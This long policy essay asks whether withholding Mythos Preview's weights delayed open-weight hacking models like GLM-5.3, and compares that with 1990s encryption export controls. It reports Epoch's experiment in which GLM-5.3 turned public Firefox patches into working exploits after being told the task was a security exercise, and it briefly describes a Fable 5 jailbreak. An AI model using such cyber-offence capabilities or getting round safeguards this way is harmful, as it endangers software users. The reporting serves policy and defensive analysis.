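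On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3's score was a little over a third of the way from Opus 4.8's to Fable 5's. Z.ai's figures seem reliable, since the British and American institutes had given GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 almost the same scores as Z.ai did. The table doesn't include Mythos Preview. DeepLearning.AI attributes the scores in the Fable 5 row to Mythos 5, which Anthropic considers only modestly better than Mythos Preview at building exploits. If that is right, GLM-5.3 was probably well behind Mythos Preview on this test.

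Results on longer attacks also suggest that GLM-5.3 trails Mythos Preview. The security company Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model. Mythos Preview succeeded in 29.2% of runs on Irregular's benchmark of similar attacks. If the scenarios were the same, GLM-5.3 can't have succeeded in more than 23% of its runs, because it never completed the other ten. Epoch's hacking index puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind closed models, which implies that it matches those released around February, before the announcement of Mythos Preview.

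The delay was therefore probably at least 143 days. GLM-5.3 could do the same kind of work as Mythos Preview, but less reliably. The next model that might have matched Mythos Preview was Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out in early November, about seven months after the announcement. Early results suggested that it might be better than GLM-5.3 at hacking, but Moonshot says it removed data about hacking before publishing the weights. If Kimi K3.1 Pro isn't a match either, the delay may not have ended by December.

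GLM-5.3 also shows how quickly an open-weight developer can narrow the gap. Z.ai built it on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and says every improvement came from further training, which included practice at finding flaws in controlled environments. The ExploitBench score more than doubled between the two releases, which were 59 days apart. A government that measured the lag in June and expected it to hold for the rest of the year would have had little warning that it was shrinking.

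### What defenders fixed

Under Glasswing, the partners scan their own software, while Anthropic scans open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Anthropic reports the flaws it finds to the *maintainers*, the often unpaid people who look after these projects. By the end of May the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Palo Alto Networks said that models including Mythos Preview had done a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, rated Mythos Preview as highly as elite human researchers.

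Outsiders can't check how many of those flaws the partners fixed. Companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can repair their own products without announcing it, and those repairs don't appear in Anthropic's public list (KIberblick, *Glasswing*, 2026). They may be the most valuable fixes, because so many people use the products. In June, the security expert Schneier complained that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it without publishing the details (*Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, 2026).

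The open-source results are public and much less impressive. Few of the flaws that Mythos Preview found have been repaired, as VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) and others have documented, although Anthropic's early checks of their quality were encouraging. In those checks, independent security firms assessed 1,752 of the flaws that the model had rated high or critical, found that 1,587 were real, and agreed with the rating for 1,094.

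| Date (2026) | Flaws | Confirmed fixed | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 1,596 reported to maintainers | 97 | 6.1% |
| 8 September | About 2,300 reported to maintainers | 202 | 8.8% |
| 8 September | 26,153 found | 202 | 0.8% |
| 2 November | 37,966 found | 217 | 0.6% |
| 30 November | 5,087 identified in 680 projects | 629 | 12.4% |

The May figures come from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group. Those for September and early November come from VulnCheck, and the latest come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). The shares aren't comparable, because some are shares of all suspected flaws and others are shares of only those that have passed further checks. The number of fixes is easier to interpret, and it rose by about one a day between 22 May and 8 September.

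The jump in fixes on Anthropic's list from 217 to 629 in November may reflect faster repairs, slow record-keeping or a different way of counting. Slow record-keeping is plausible because, by 9 November, VulnCheck had found 442 entries crediting Anthropic in the public catalogue of software flaws, about twice the number of fixes on the list. Developers often publish such an entry together with the fix, so the earlier totals were probably too low.

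Much of the delay came before maintainers heard about a flaw. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says that by 8 October the company had found over 29,000 possible flaws, but its staff had been able to review only about 6,000. Anthropic's new scanning service is free to any project that joins. VulnCheck objects that the service leaves maintainers to check the findings, and says that the curl project rejected 19 of 34 published reports. Curl is unusually well tested, so the rejection rate elsewhere may be lower.

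The industry's disclosure rules also limited what defenders could do before 28 August. A finder usually waits 90 days before publishing a flaw, or about 45 days after a patch, so that users have time to update. Any flaw that Glasswing found after 30 May could still have been secret and unrepaired when GLM-5.3 came out. Anthropic plans to cut the period to 30 days for serious flaws in January 2027. This would put more pressure on developers to fix them, but would leave users less protected when developers miss the deadline.

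The earlier worked example assumed that defenders fix 30% of the weaknesses, which would avert 360 incidents in the following year. The same calculation gives about 106 incidents using the September share of reported flaws that were fixed, 8.8%, and about ten using the fixed share of all flaws found, 0.8%. Both estimates could be far too low if the partners fixed the flaws that mattered most, or too high if maintainers would have made the same repairs after an open release. But on the public record, Glasswing used its preparation window mainly to find flaws rather than fix them.

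### Epoch's attacks on Firefox

Published patches also alert attackers to flaws, and open-source developers often publish a fix in their code before the update reaches users. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) of Epoch call the time in between the *patch gap*. They tested whether GLM-5.3 could use new fixes to build attacks, giving it only the information that was public when each version of Firefox came out.

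GLM-5.3 compromised all six versions that Mozilla released between 17 September and 26 October. In each case it built a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer as soon as the page loaded. Computing cost about $1,000 per version, and the fastest attempt took 12 hours. Mozilla now issues an update every week, so at that price an attacker could compromise every release for about $52,000 a year.

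The researchers spent more than $100,000 on Firefox, including preliminary tests and a realistic practice environment. An attacker starting from scratch would have to pay some of that too. Attacks on the most recent versions also needed a second flaw that nobody had published. Mozilla fixed that flaw on 27 October after the researchers reported it, which should make similar attacks harder.

The researchers spent about another $100,000 on similar attacks on Chrome, but these failed. They don't regard this as proof that Chrome is safe from open-weight models, because better instructions or a stronger model might succeed. Le Fil IA (2026), an automated French news summary, reports that in Anthropic's study GLM-5.3 Flash built a reliable attack on Chrome for $20.40. The two results may not conflict, because a test that gives the model a known flaw is much easier than one that asks it to break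 into the current version of the browser.

Mozilla was a Glasswing partner, so Firefox was probably better prepared than most software, but months of work with Mythos Preview hadn't protected it from an open-weight model. The weakness was the time fixes took to reach users, which finding more flaws doesn't shorten. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship and releasing them faster. Developers could have started doing both in April without access to Mythos Preview.

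The experiment is weaker evidence about downloadable weights. The researchers used GLM-5.3 through hosted services, including Z.ai's own, and told the model that the task was a security exercise. No provider blocked them. An attacker could have done the same without downloading the weights. Open weights still mattered indirectly, because they let many companies host the model, so someone banned by one provider can go to another.

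### Would an open release in April have been "more or less fine"?

In the autumn of 2026, Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if the weights of Mythos Preview had come out in April. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) repeats and defends the passage. Lambert expected more security incidents and agreed that a leak would have been bad for society, but he thought it would have accelerated an existing trend rather than created a new kind of danger. His evidence was that GLM-5.3 had reached the same threshold, and that more than a month later there was little public sign of a change.

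The warnings in April were stronger. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the *80,000 Hours* podcast, said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got the model. Anthropic wrote that if such abilities spread, the effects "could be severe" for economies, public safety and national security. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, predicted chaos because attackers would have previously unknown flaws to exploit in almost all software. Lambert considers Mowshowitz's warning the most reasonable of the three.

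Lambert's argument depends on GLM-5.3 being about as dangerous as Mythos Preview, which the exploit tests make doubtful. It also assumes that a month or so is long enough for harm to appear, but criminals need time to adopt a new tool, and investigators need time to discover how they used it. The most important assumption is that conditions in September were like those in April. By September, defenders had had nearly five months to prepare, so a supporter of withholding can argue that the calm resulted from the delay.

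That reply needs evidence that the preparation made a difference. About 200 confirmed open-source fixes can't by themselves explain why September was calm. If the preparation achieved little, conditions in September were much like those in April, and Lambert's comparison is fair. Any large benefit must have come mostly from fixes made inside companies like Microsoft and Cisco, which outsiders can't count. Those companies could help settle the argument by publishing how many serious flaws they fixed before 28 August and how many of those flaws GLM-5.3 can find.

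Cost is another reason to doubt the predictions of disaster. In April, Lambert guessed in Interconnects that a model like Mythos Preview might have 8 trillion weights and need about 100 high-end chips, at roughly $10,000 a day, though he warned readers not to take the numbers as fact. If they are roughly right, the model would have been about ten times the size of GLM-5.3, which has 753 billion weights, and fewer criminals could have run it. States and large criminal groups, which were among the attackers Wiblin worried about, could still have afforded it.

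In the same April article, Lambert called it "a total blessing" that open models usually took six to 18 months to reproduce what closed laboratories could do, but he objected to restricting open-weight models by law because of fears about one system. The actual delay, at 4.7 months or somewhat more, may have been shorter than the one he was relying on.

The Stimson Center, a think tank, takes a position between the two camps. It accepts that temporarily restricting the first model of this kind may have been right, but argues that governments and companies spent too much effort on limiting access and too little on patching. In June it expected an open model with similar abilities within a year, and GLM-5.3 came out two months later.

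### The wave of flaws in October 2026

In October 2026, developers disclosed so many critical flaws that people began calling the month "Black October". The best known was PHP2Shell, a pair of flaws in PHP, the programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites. PHP's developers issued emergency fixes on 21 October. Security researchers had reported the flaws after audits with OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (October 2026).

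News of the flaws leaked early, and many people feared that attackers using AI would exploit them before fixes were in place. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (December 2026) describes how the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, among others, temporarily limited access to their sites. By 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (October 2026) reported no mass exploitation.

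On 30 October, Lambert largely stood by the claim but said he was nervous about it. He conceded that "fine" was perhaps the wrong word for an expensive change that the whole software industry would have to make. He mentioned critical flaws in GitLab, which companies use to store and manage code, and press reports that security teams were under strain. He also noted that the cryptocurrency exchange Binance had paused withdrawals because hackers were suspected of stealing billions, but he considers that poor evidence because such thefts were common before AI could help with them.

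These events don't show that publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 caused a wave of attacks. Researchers found the PHP flaws with hosted models from American companies, and they would have found them even if Z.ai had released nothing. Lambert names no incident that investigators have traced to GLM-5.3. VulnCheck knew of only two flaws that attackers had used among the 442 catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic. That could mean that fixes generally came in time, or that attackers use only a small fraction of known flaws.

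The record since August fits Lambert's prediction of faster but familiar trouble better than Wiblin's prediction of disaster. But it covers only about three months, and the PHP emergency shows how much can depend on a few days. If attackers had used a private copy of a capable model to find those flaws first, PHP's developers might have learned about them from the victims. Withholding Mythos Preview made that less likely in the spring and summer of 2026, though nobody can say by how much.

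### Restricted access and private weights

Anthropic withheld public access to Mythos Preview as well as its weights, so the case overstates what keeping weights private achieves by itself. For the first 63 days, only approved organisations could use the model, and the fixes partners made in that time are a benefit of vetted access. The public could buy access to Fable 5 from 9 June, except during a suspension that followed a US government order that month. Only the remaining 80 days, less the suspension, resemble the ordinary policy of selling access to a model while keeping its weights private.

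If Anthropic had sold Mythos Preview with safeguards to everyone on 7 April, the Glasswing partners would have lost their exclusive head start, but anyone who wanted to use such a model without supervision would still have had to wait for an open-weight model to match it. Criminals could have tried to disguise their requests or find a jailbreak. Amazon reported a jailbreak in Fable 5 to the White House on 12 June, three days after that model went on sale, so some criminals might have succeeded quickly.

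Public access might also have helped Z.ai catch up through distillation. The evidence for this is thin, because Z.ai attributes GLM-5.3's hacking ability to practice tasks, which don't require copying another model. Fable 5 was on sale, with safeguards against distillation, during part of GLM-5.3's training. The interval might therefore have been about as long if Anthropic had sold the model from the start.

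The release of GPT-5.5 comes closest to a test of that policy. From 23 April, OpenAI sold the general public access to the model, which was about as good at hacking as the early version of Mythos Preview, but kept the weights. Epoch reports that sceptics cited the lack of a catastrophe afterwards as a reason to doubt Anthropic's warnings. The lack of a catastrophe is better evidence that a company can sell such a model under safeguards than that it could safely have published the weights, because GPT-5.5's users were subject to OpenAI's filters and account bans. GPT-5.5 was also clearly weaker at building exploits than the version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic gave its partners, so we can't tell from its release what would have happened if Anthropic had sold that version to the public.

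## What did export controls on strong cryptography achieve, and does the comparison hold?

For most of the 1990s, the US government restricted the export of strong encryption to slow its spread. Programmers in other countries had it anyway, but people using ordinary office software and web browsers waited years longer. This is a useful comparison for withheld weights because both involve holding back a file that anyone can copy for almost nothing. An estimate of the delay depends heavily on whether it measures the time until a tool exists or the time until most people use it.

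### What key length means

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The key is a string of bits, each 0 or 1. If the scrambling method is sound, an eavesdropper can do no better than try one key after another, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys to try.

A 40-bit key can have 2⁴⁰ values, about 1.1 trillion. In January 1996 a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology broke a message with a 40-bit key on one $83,000 graphics computer, according to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). The computer tried about 830,000 keys a second, so trying them all would have taken 15 days. It found the right key after eight days. A 128-bit key has 2⁸⁸ times as many values, and the same computer would need about 13 trillion trillion years to try them all. A billion computers, each a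 billion times as fast, would still need 13 million years.

For key lengths in between, whether an attacker can break the encryption depends on their budget. The student's computer would have needed about 2,750 years to try every 56-bit key, but an intelligence agency with 10,000 such computers could have done it in 100 days.

Two computers that have never communicated before also need a safe way to agree on a key. They use *public-key cryptography*, which relies on hard mathematical problems, such as finding the two large prime factors of a number. These problems can be solved faster than by trying every possible answer, so public keys must be much longer to give the same protection. US rules limited public keys in mass-market software for export to 512 bits, which is weak.

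### How the US rules worked

Until late 1996, US law classed most encryption products as munitions. A company needed a State Department licence to sell one abroad. The department took advice from the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, and could take as long as it liked. No court could review its decision. The company also had to name the final customer, and Diffie and Landau (2000) point out in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* that this was often impossible for software sold through resellers. Diffie, who helped invent public-key cryptography, and Landau both worked for Sun Microsystems, a computer company with an interest in looser rules.

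In 1992 the US government agreed with the software industry that mass-market programs could get quick export approval if they used one of two specified ciphers with a key of no more than 40 bits. The National Research Council's panel looked for an analytical reason for choosing 40 and found none. It thought the number was probably a political compromise.

Some customers could get stronger encryption than the export controls normally allowed. Banks could buy encryption of any strength for moving money, because the government wanted to protect the financial system. American-controlled companies could usually get a licence to use strong encryption in their foreign offices.

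| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 1992 | Quick approval for mass-market software with keys of up to 40 bits |
| Late 1996 | The Commerce Department takes over most encryption exports; companies may export 56-bit products if they promise to develop ways for the authorities to recover keys |
| September 1998 | Companies may export 56-bit products without that promise |
| January 2000 | Companies may export retail products with keys of any length after a single review |
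| July 2000 | Companies no longer need licences for exports to the European Union and several other countries |

The move to the Commerce Department changed less than it seemed to, because the State Department's licensing staff moved too. The January 2000 rules mattered more. A company could ship a retail product if it heard nothing from the government within 30 days, and people who published source code, the human-readable text of a program, only had to notify the government. According to the Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001), the government could still review sales of strong encryption to foreign governments, military organisations and "nations of concern".

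### Strong encryption outside the United States

By the time of the 1992 agreement, the government had lost control of the underlying knowledge. In the 1970s IBM researchers developed the cipher that became the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which has a 56-bit key, and academics published the ideas behind public-key cryptography. The NSA hoped that a committee of the American Council on Education would recommend legal limits on such research, but the committee proposed only that researchers voluntarily send their papers to the NSA for comment. By 1991 researchers in Switzerland had published IDEA, a cipher with a 128-bit key. Skilled programmers abroad could therefore use a strong cipher before American companies got permission to export weak ones.

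In 1991 Philip Zimmermann, an American programmer with no background in cryptography, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email. Its keys were far longer than the export rules allowed, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. A federal grand jury investigated for over a year and then dropped the case without explanation. Diffie and Landau suspect that MIT Press contributed to this outcome by publishing PGP's source code as a book, in a typeface that computers can easily scan. The government didn't dispute that the constitutional right to free speech protected the book.

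Foreign companies also sold encryption. Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999), in *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*, found 805 products from 35 countries outside the United States, up from 656 from 29 countries in December 1997. Britain had the most, with 139, followed by Germany with 104. At least 167, about a fifth, used ciphers stronger than DES. Some were libraries that let other programmers add encryption to their own software. Baltimore Technologies, an Irish and British company, sold several such libraries and a program that sent a browser's traffic through 128-bit encryption when the browser allowed only 40 bits.

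Americans for Computer Privacy, which campaigned against the controls, paid for part of the survey. The survey's list of products is easy to check, but its judgement that foreign products were on average as good as American ones is more doubtful. In 1996 the National Research Council's panel read the brochures and manuals of some foreign products and found serious mistakes. One British program accepted keys of a single character. But the panel didn't think American products were any safer. It cited an amateur who had opened "protected" files from four of eight popular American programs in less than two hours.

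The survey also counted products rather than users, so a program with ten customers counted as much as one with ten million. The 805 products are good evidence that strong encryption was available, but poor evidence that many people used it.

### Strong encryption in everyday software

The National Research Council concluded that the controls had noticeably slowed the use of encryption around the world. American companies made over half of the world's information technology sales, and the rules limited their exports of encryption. Few foreign companies filled the gap with general-purpose software that had built-in encryption. A study by the Commerce Department and the NSA, published in January 1996, found no such foreign products.

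Built-in encryption mattered because hardly anyone buys software, such as a word processor or browser, for its security. People use whatever protection comes with it. The panel estimated that hundreds of thousands of people had the skill to download an encryption program from the internet. But a separate program was less convenient, came with little support and might not work as described, so most companies wouldn't rely on one.

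The rules also weakened encryption inside the United States, where no law limited it. Netscape sold Americans a boxed version of its browser with 128-bit encryption, but the version it offered for download had only 40 bits because foreigners could download it too. Downloading was easier, so more Americans used the weak version. Other companies didn't want to pay to make and support two versions, so they sold the weak one everywhere. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology*, the Clinton administration relied on this reluctance to influence what Americans could buy.

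Netscape's two versions also give a rough measure of the delay. By February 1996 American customers could buy the browser with 128-bit encryption. Most foreign customers could not get the same strength in mass-market American software until January 2000, about four years later. Counted from the 1992 agreement, the delay was nearly eight years. Diffie and Landau judge that US policy prevented widespread encryption for 40 of the 50 years after the Second World War.

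The 40-year figure probably overstates the controls' effect, since for much of that time few people outside governments wanted encryption. Even in 1996 the National Research Council couldn't separate the effect of the rules from a general lack of interest in security. Diffie and Landau themselves wrote in 2000 that encryption still protected only a tiny fraction of the world's communications, which they attributed partly to technical difficulty and weak demand. Four years is a fair estimate of how long the rules kept strong encryption out of a leading browser. It is harder to estimate how long they delayed people from protecting their messages, because many wouldn't have done so even without the rules.

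Customers with a strong reason to want encryption didn't have to wait for the US to relax its export controls. German banks couldn't get strong encryption in Netscape's or Microsoft's browsers, so they bought it from Brokat, a German company founded in 1994. A US government advisory committee reported in 1998 that Brokat had half of the European market for internet banking software, although encryption made up at most a tenth of its revenue.

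The two delays differed because of who had to act. One competent programmer anywhere could make strong encryption available, but only a few large companies could distribute it to hundreds of millions of people. Nearly all of those companies were American, and most earned more than half their revenue abroad, so they couldn't ignore the export rules.

### Was the slow spread worth having?

Export controls on strong encryption were meant to delay the government's loss of access to communications. Senior intelligence officials told the National Research Council's panel that they would inevitably be able to read less over time. Major powers already used their own encryption that the NSA couldn't break, so the benefit came from everyone else, including smaller governments, companies and individuals who used whatever their software offered.

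Diffie and Landau explain why even weak encryption would have hindered the NSA if enough people had used it. Interception equipment has a fraction of a second to select which messages to record. If few people encrypt their messages, encryption itself marks a message as interesting, but if most people do, the equipment can't identify which messages are worth the effort, and recording them all fills up the disks. An agency can easily break one message encrypted with a 40-bit key, but it can't break millions a day.

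On this reasoning, each year of delay gave the government another year of readable messages. Outsiders can't judge what those messages were worth, because the results of interception are secret. The National Research Council's panel was better able than most to judge, since 13 of its 16 members had security clearances and several had held senior government posts. It concluded that the advantages of wider encryption outweighed the disadvantages, but it recommended relaxing the controls gradually rather than abolishing them, which suggests that it still saw some value in delay.

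The harm from the export controls was hard to measure. Estimates of the affected market ranged from a few hundred million dollars a year to many tens of billions. The panel also described a break-in at a multinational company's customer support office in China, where intruders apparently copied computer files. Encrypting the files would have limited the damage, but the export rules had made that difficult because a Chinese company owned the office.

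### The weak encryption left behind

The longest-lasting harm from the export controls appeared 15 years after the rules changed. Companies had built weak encryption modes into web browsers and servers so that they could export the software. When a browser contacts a website, the two negotiate which kind of encryption to use, and many servers still accepted the weak "export-grade" kinds long after anyone needed them.

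Researchers announced an attack called FREAK in March 2015. The attacker sits between a user and a website, perhaps on a public Wi-Fi network, and alters their negotiation so that the server offers a 512-bit public key. Because of a software bug, many browsers, including Safari, Internet Explorer and the standard Android browser, accepted the weak key although they hadn't asked for one.

Virus Bulletin's *FREAK attack takes HTTPS connections back to 1990s security* (2015) reports that researchers spent about $100 to break the weak key used by the NSA's website. They could then insert content into the site, though they didn't get into the agency's network. Servers usually kept the same weak key until someone restarted them, which happened rarely, so an attacker could spend the $100 once and read many people's traffic.

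Logjam, also from 2015, was an attack on Diffie-Hellman, another method of agreeing on a key. Adrian, Halderman and colleagues found that 82% of the vulnerable servers used the same 512-bit number. After a week of computing on that number, the researchers could break individual connections in about a minute.

DROWN followed in March 2016. It used an obsolete 1990s protocol to decrypt modern connections. Many servers still supported the old protocol alongside the modern one, and a website could be at risk if its email server used the same key and still accepted the old protocol. Aviram, Schinzel and colleagues (2016) reported in slides that the attack took eight hours on rented computers and cost $440. They traced all three attacks to export rules, which led to weak public keys in the case of FREAK and Logjam and weak ciphers in the case of DROWN.

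| Attack | All secure web servers | Those with certificates that browsers trust | The million most popular domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| FREAK (2015) | 26.3% | 36.7% | 9.6% |
| Logjam (2015) | – | 3.4% | 8.4% |
| DROWN (2016) | 33% | 22% | 25% |

The FREAK figures come from daily internet scans by Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015). Halderman, Heninger and colleagues found that Logjam also affected 14.8% of the servers that pass encrypted email to one another.

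The percentages measure exposure rather than harm. An attacker had to get between the user and the server or record their traffic, and nobody has counted victims. Many operators reacted quickly once they knew, and the share of servers with trusted certificates that were open to FREAK fell from 36.7% to 6.5%. Software developers and server operators share the blame with the government, since they had 15 years to remove the weak modes. But nobody would have needed to remove them if the export rules hadn't given companies a reason to add them.

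Withholding AI weights doesn't put a weakness into anyone else's software, as the export controls on cryptography did. A closer parallel would be a rule that allowed companies to export only deliberately weakened models. Even then, defenders could choose another model, whereas a browser user in 2015 couldn't tell that the connection had switched to a weak key.

### Where the comparison holds

Strong encryption and AI weights are both easy to copy, and no one can recall either once it is public. They differ in other ways, some of which favour withholding weights.

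| | Strong encryption in the 1990s | Leading AI models in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What it takes to make an equal | A published method and a good programmer | Large amounts of computing, data and skilled staff |
| Copying the finished product | Almost free | Almost free |
| Hardware needed to run it | An ordinary computer | Usually data-centre chips |
| Who gains most from wide use | People protecting their own information | Attackers and defenders, depending on the ability |
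| Supplier's control after a sale | Almost none | Monitoring and bans, if the supplier hosts the model |

The clearest difference between encryption software and AI models is the cost of training. Zimmermann wrote PGP without a laboratory or a large budget, using methods published in journals. The first downloadable model to match GPT-3 took 23 months and millions of dollars. Developers of expensive models can therefore expect some delay before a match is available, which the US government never got with encryption.

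Encryption also had more suppliers than the strongest open-weight models do. Hoffman and colleagues found 512 foreign companies, in at least 67 countries, that made or distributed encryption products. No government could have persuaded them all to stop. In 2026 only a few companies, most of them Chinese, publish weights for models close to the best closed ones. If those companies agreed to wait, or their governments made them, the delay would be longer.

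American export rules slowed the everyday use of encryption because American companies dominated the software market. The United States doesn't have that advantage with downloadable models. It can restrict what American developers publish, but people abroad can already download Chinese models instead.

Anyone with a home computer could run PGP as soon as they downloaded it, but the largest open-weight models need hardware that few people own. Most people therefore have to wait for a smaller model they can run. This delay resembles the slow spread of encryption in everyday software, but it happens without any export rule.

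Encryption mainly protects the person who uses it, so the government's delaying it mostly hurt businesses and individuals who wanted to keep their information safe, and helped eavesdroppers. Withholding a model that builds exploits can instead hinder attackers and protect their targets, especially if defenders get vetted access in the meantime. The case for letting a tool spread is therefore weaker for such a model than it was for encryption. It still has some force because defenders sometimes need an open-weight model, as Hugging Face did in July.

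Export controls and withheld weights also have to stop different people. An intelligence agency gains if millions of people don't bother to encrypt their messages, even if a few experts do. A developer worried about engineered viruses or attacks on hospitals has to stop the few people who would attempt them. A determined attacker will look for the best available model, just as German banks looked for Brokat. For that kind of danger, the relevant precedent is that strong encryption became available abroad immediately.

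The four-year delay in everyday software is a better guide to casual misuse. Many people who asked Grok to undress women in photographs would probably never have installed an image model on their own computers. For them, a popular service's defaults matter a lot, as they did for browser users in the 1990s.

### Did encryption have anything like hosted access?

The nearest equivalent to a hosted AI model was Clipper, an encryption system that the Clinton administration promoted in 1993. Its 80-bit cipher was much stronger than DES, but federal agencies would hold copies of the keys so that the authorities could read messages when they needed to. As with a hosted model, the customer would get a powerful tool while somebody else kept the means to supervise its use.

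Few people wanted Clipper, because they could get encryption without a spare key elsewhere and because letting an outsider read the messages defeated much of the purpose of encrypting them. Foreign companies and governments also used later American proposals of this kind to suggest that all American products had a back door, according to the advisory committee's 1998 report. Users of hosted AI models give up privacy too, but they get a better model than they could download and don't have to buy chips. Hosted access has succeeded commercially for those reasons, so Clipper's failure is weak evidence that customers will reject supervision of AI.

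The bank exemption resembled vetted access, since approved customers got full-strength encryption while others got a weaker version. But the software ran on the bank's own computers, so the US government couldn't switch it off. If a buyer broke the conditions of a licence, the government could prosecute, refuse further exports or ask a foreign government for help, all of which the National Research Council called potentially slow and uncertain. The developer of a hosted AI model can switch it off, and in June 2026 the US government made one developer do so.

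### Export controls on AI models

The United States first tried to control model weights in January 2025. The Commerce Department's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* would have required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. It exempted published weights and closed models less capable than the best open-weight one. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of the rule, the department announced that it was rescinding it. The rule therefore provides no evidence about how well such controls work, but its exemptions show that officials had accepted one lesson from PGP, which was not to try to control what anyone could already download.

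The US government's June 2026 action targeted hosted access. Anthropic received a letter on 12 June, three days after it began selling Fable 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter ordered it to cut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. To ensure compliance, the company disabled both models for all customers. Its other models stayed available.

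A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The legal basis is less clear. Anthropic says the letter cited national security authorities without detailing the concern. VPNCentral's *U.S. Export Control Directive Forces Anthropic to Disable Claude Fable 5* suggests that it was an "is informed" letter, which the department can use to tell a particular company that it needs a licence for a particular export. US export law can also treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, which would explain why the order covered Anthropic's staff. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes the order as the first known use of US export controls against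 a particular advanced model.

The government appears to have acted because of a jailbreak. Anthropic said the technique amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws, and had turned up only a few minor flaws that were already known. The company found that other public models, including GPT-5.5, could do the same without a jailbreak. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but if its account is right, the order withheld an ability that people could get elsewhere, which is the mistake the January 2025 rule had tried to avoid.

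The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June, after 18 days (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Access began to return on 1 July (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*).

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, four days into the suspension. The timing was embarrassing for the US government, since foreigners who had just lost access to a supervised American model could now download an unsupervised Chinese one. The order couldn't affect people who were content with a slightly weaker model. But the release doesn't show that the order was pointless, because GLM-5.2 was about four months behind the best closed models at hacking and was no substitute for Fable 5.

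Nobody has shown that the suspension prevented any attacks. It cut off access to Fable 5, which Anthropic said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and to Mythos 5, which vetted organisations used for defence. *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, called the order the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to advanced AI. But the suspension lasted only 18 days, while open-weight developers usually need months to catch up.

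The episode is better evidence about control than about delay. The government could stop the use of both models within hours because Anthropic held the only authorised copies. Officials had no such power over PGP in the 1990s or GLM-5.2 in 2026. The order was aimed at foreigners but cut off everyone, because Anthropic had no quick way to separate American users from foreign ones. The 40-bit limit had similarly weakened encryption for Americans.

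China's government could delay open weights more than the US government could, because the best downloadable models are Chinese. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026) reports that the draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas, but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The American order of June instead cut off hosted access to models whose weights had never left the company.

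The Chinese draft exempts technology already made public in open-source releases or papers. It would also simplify licensing for open-source exports, and the commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026) adds that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect. Moonshot still published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November. If the final rules let officials hold back the next such model for several months, they could delay its spread for longer than the US government did in June, unless a company outside China released an equal model first.
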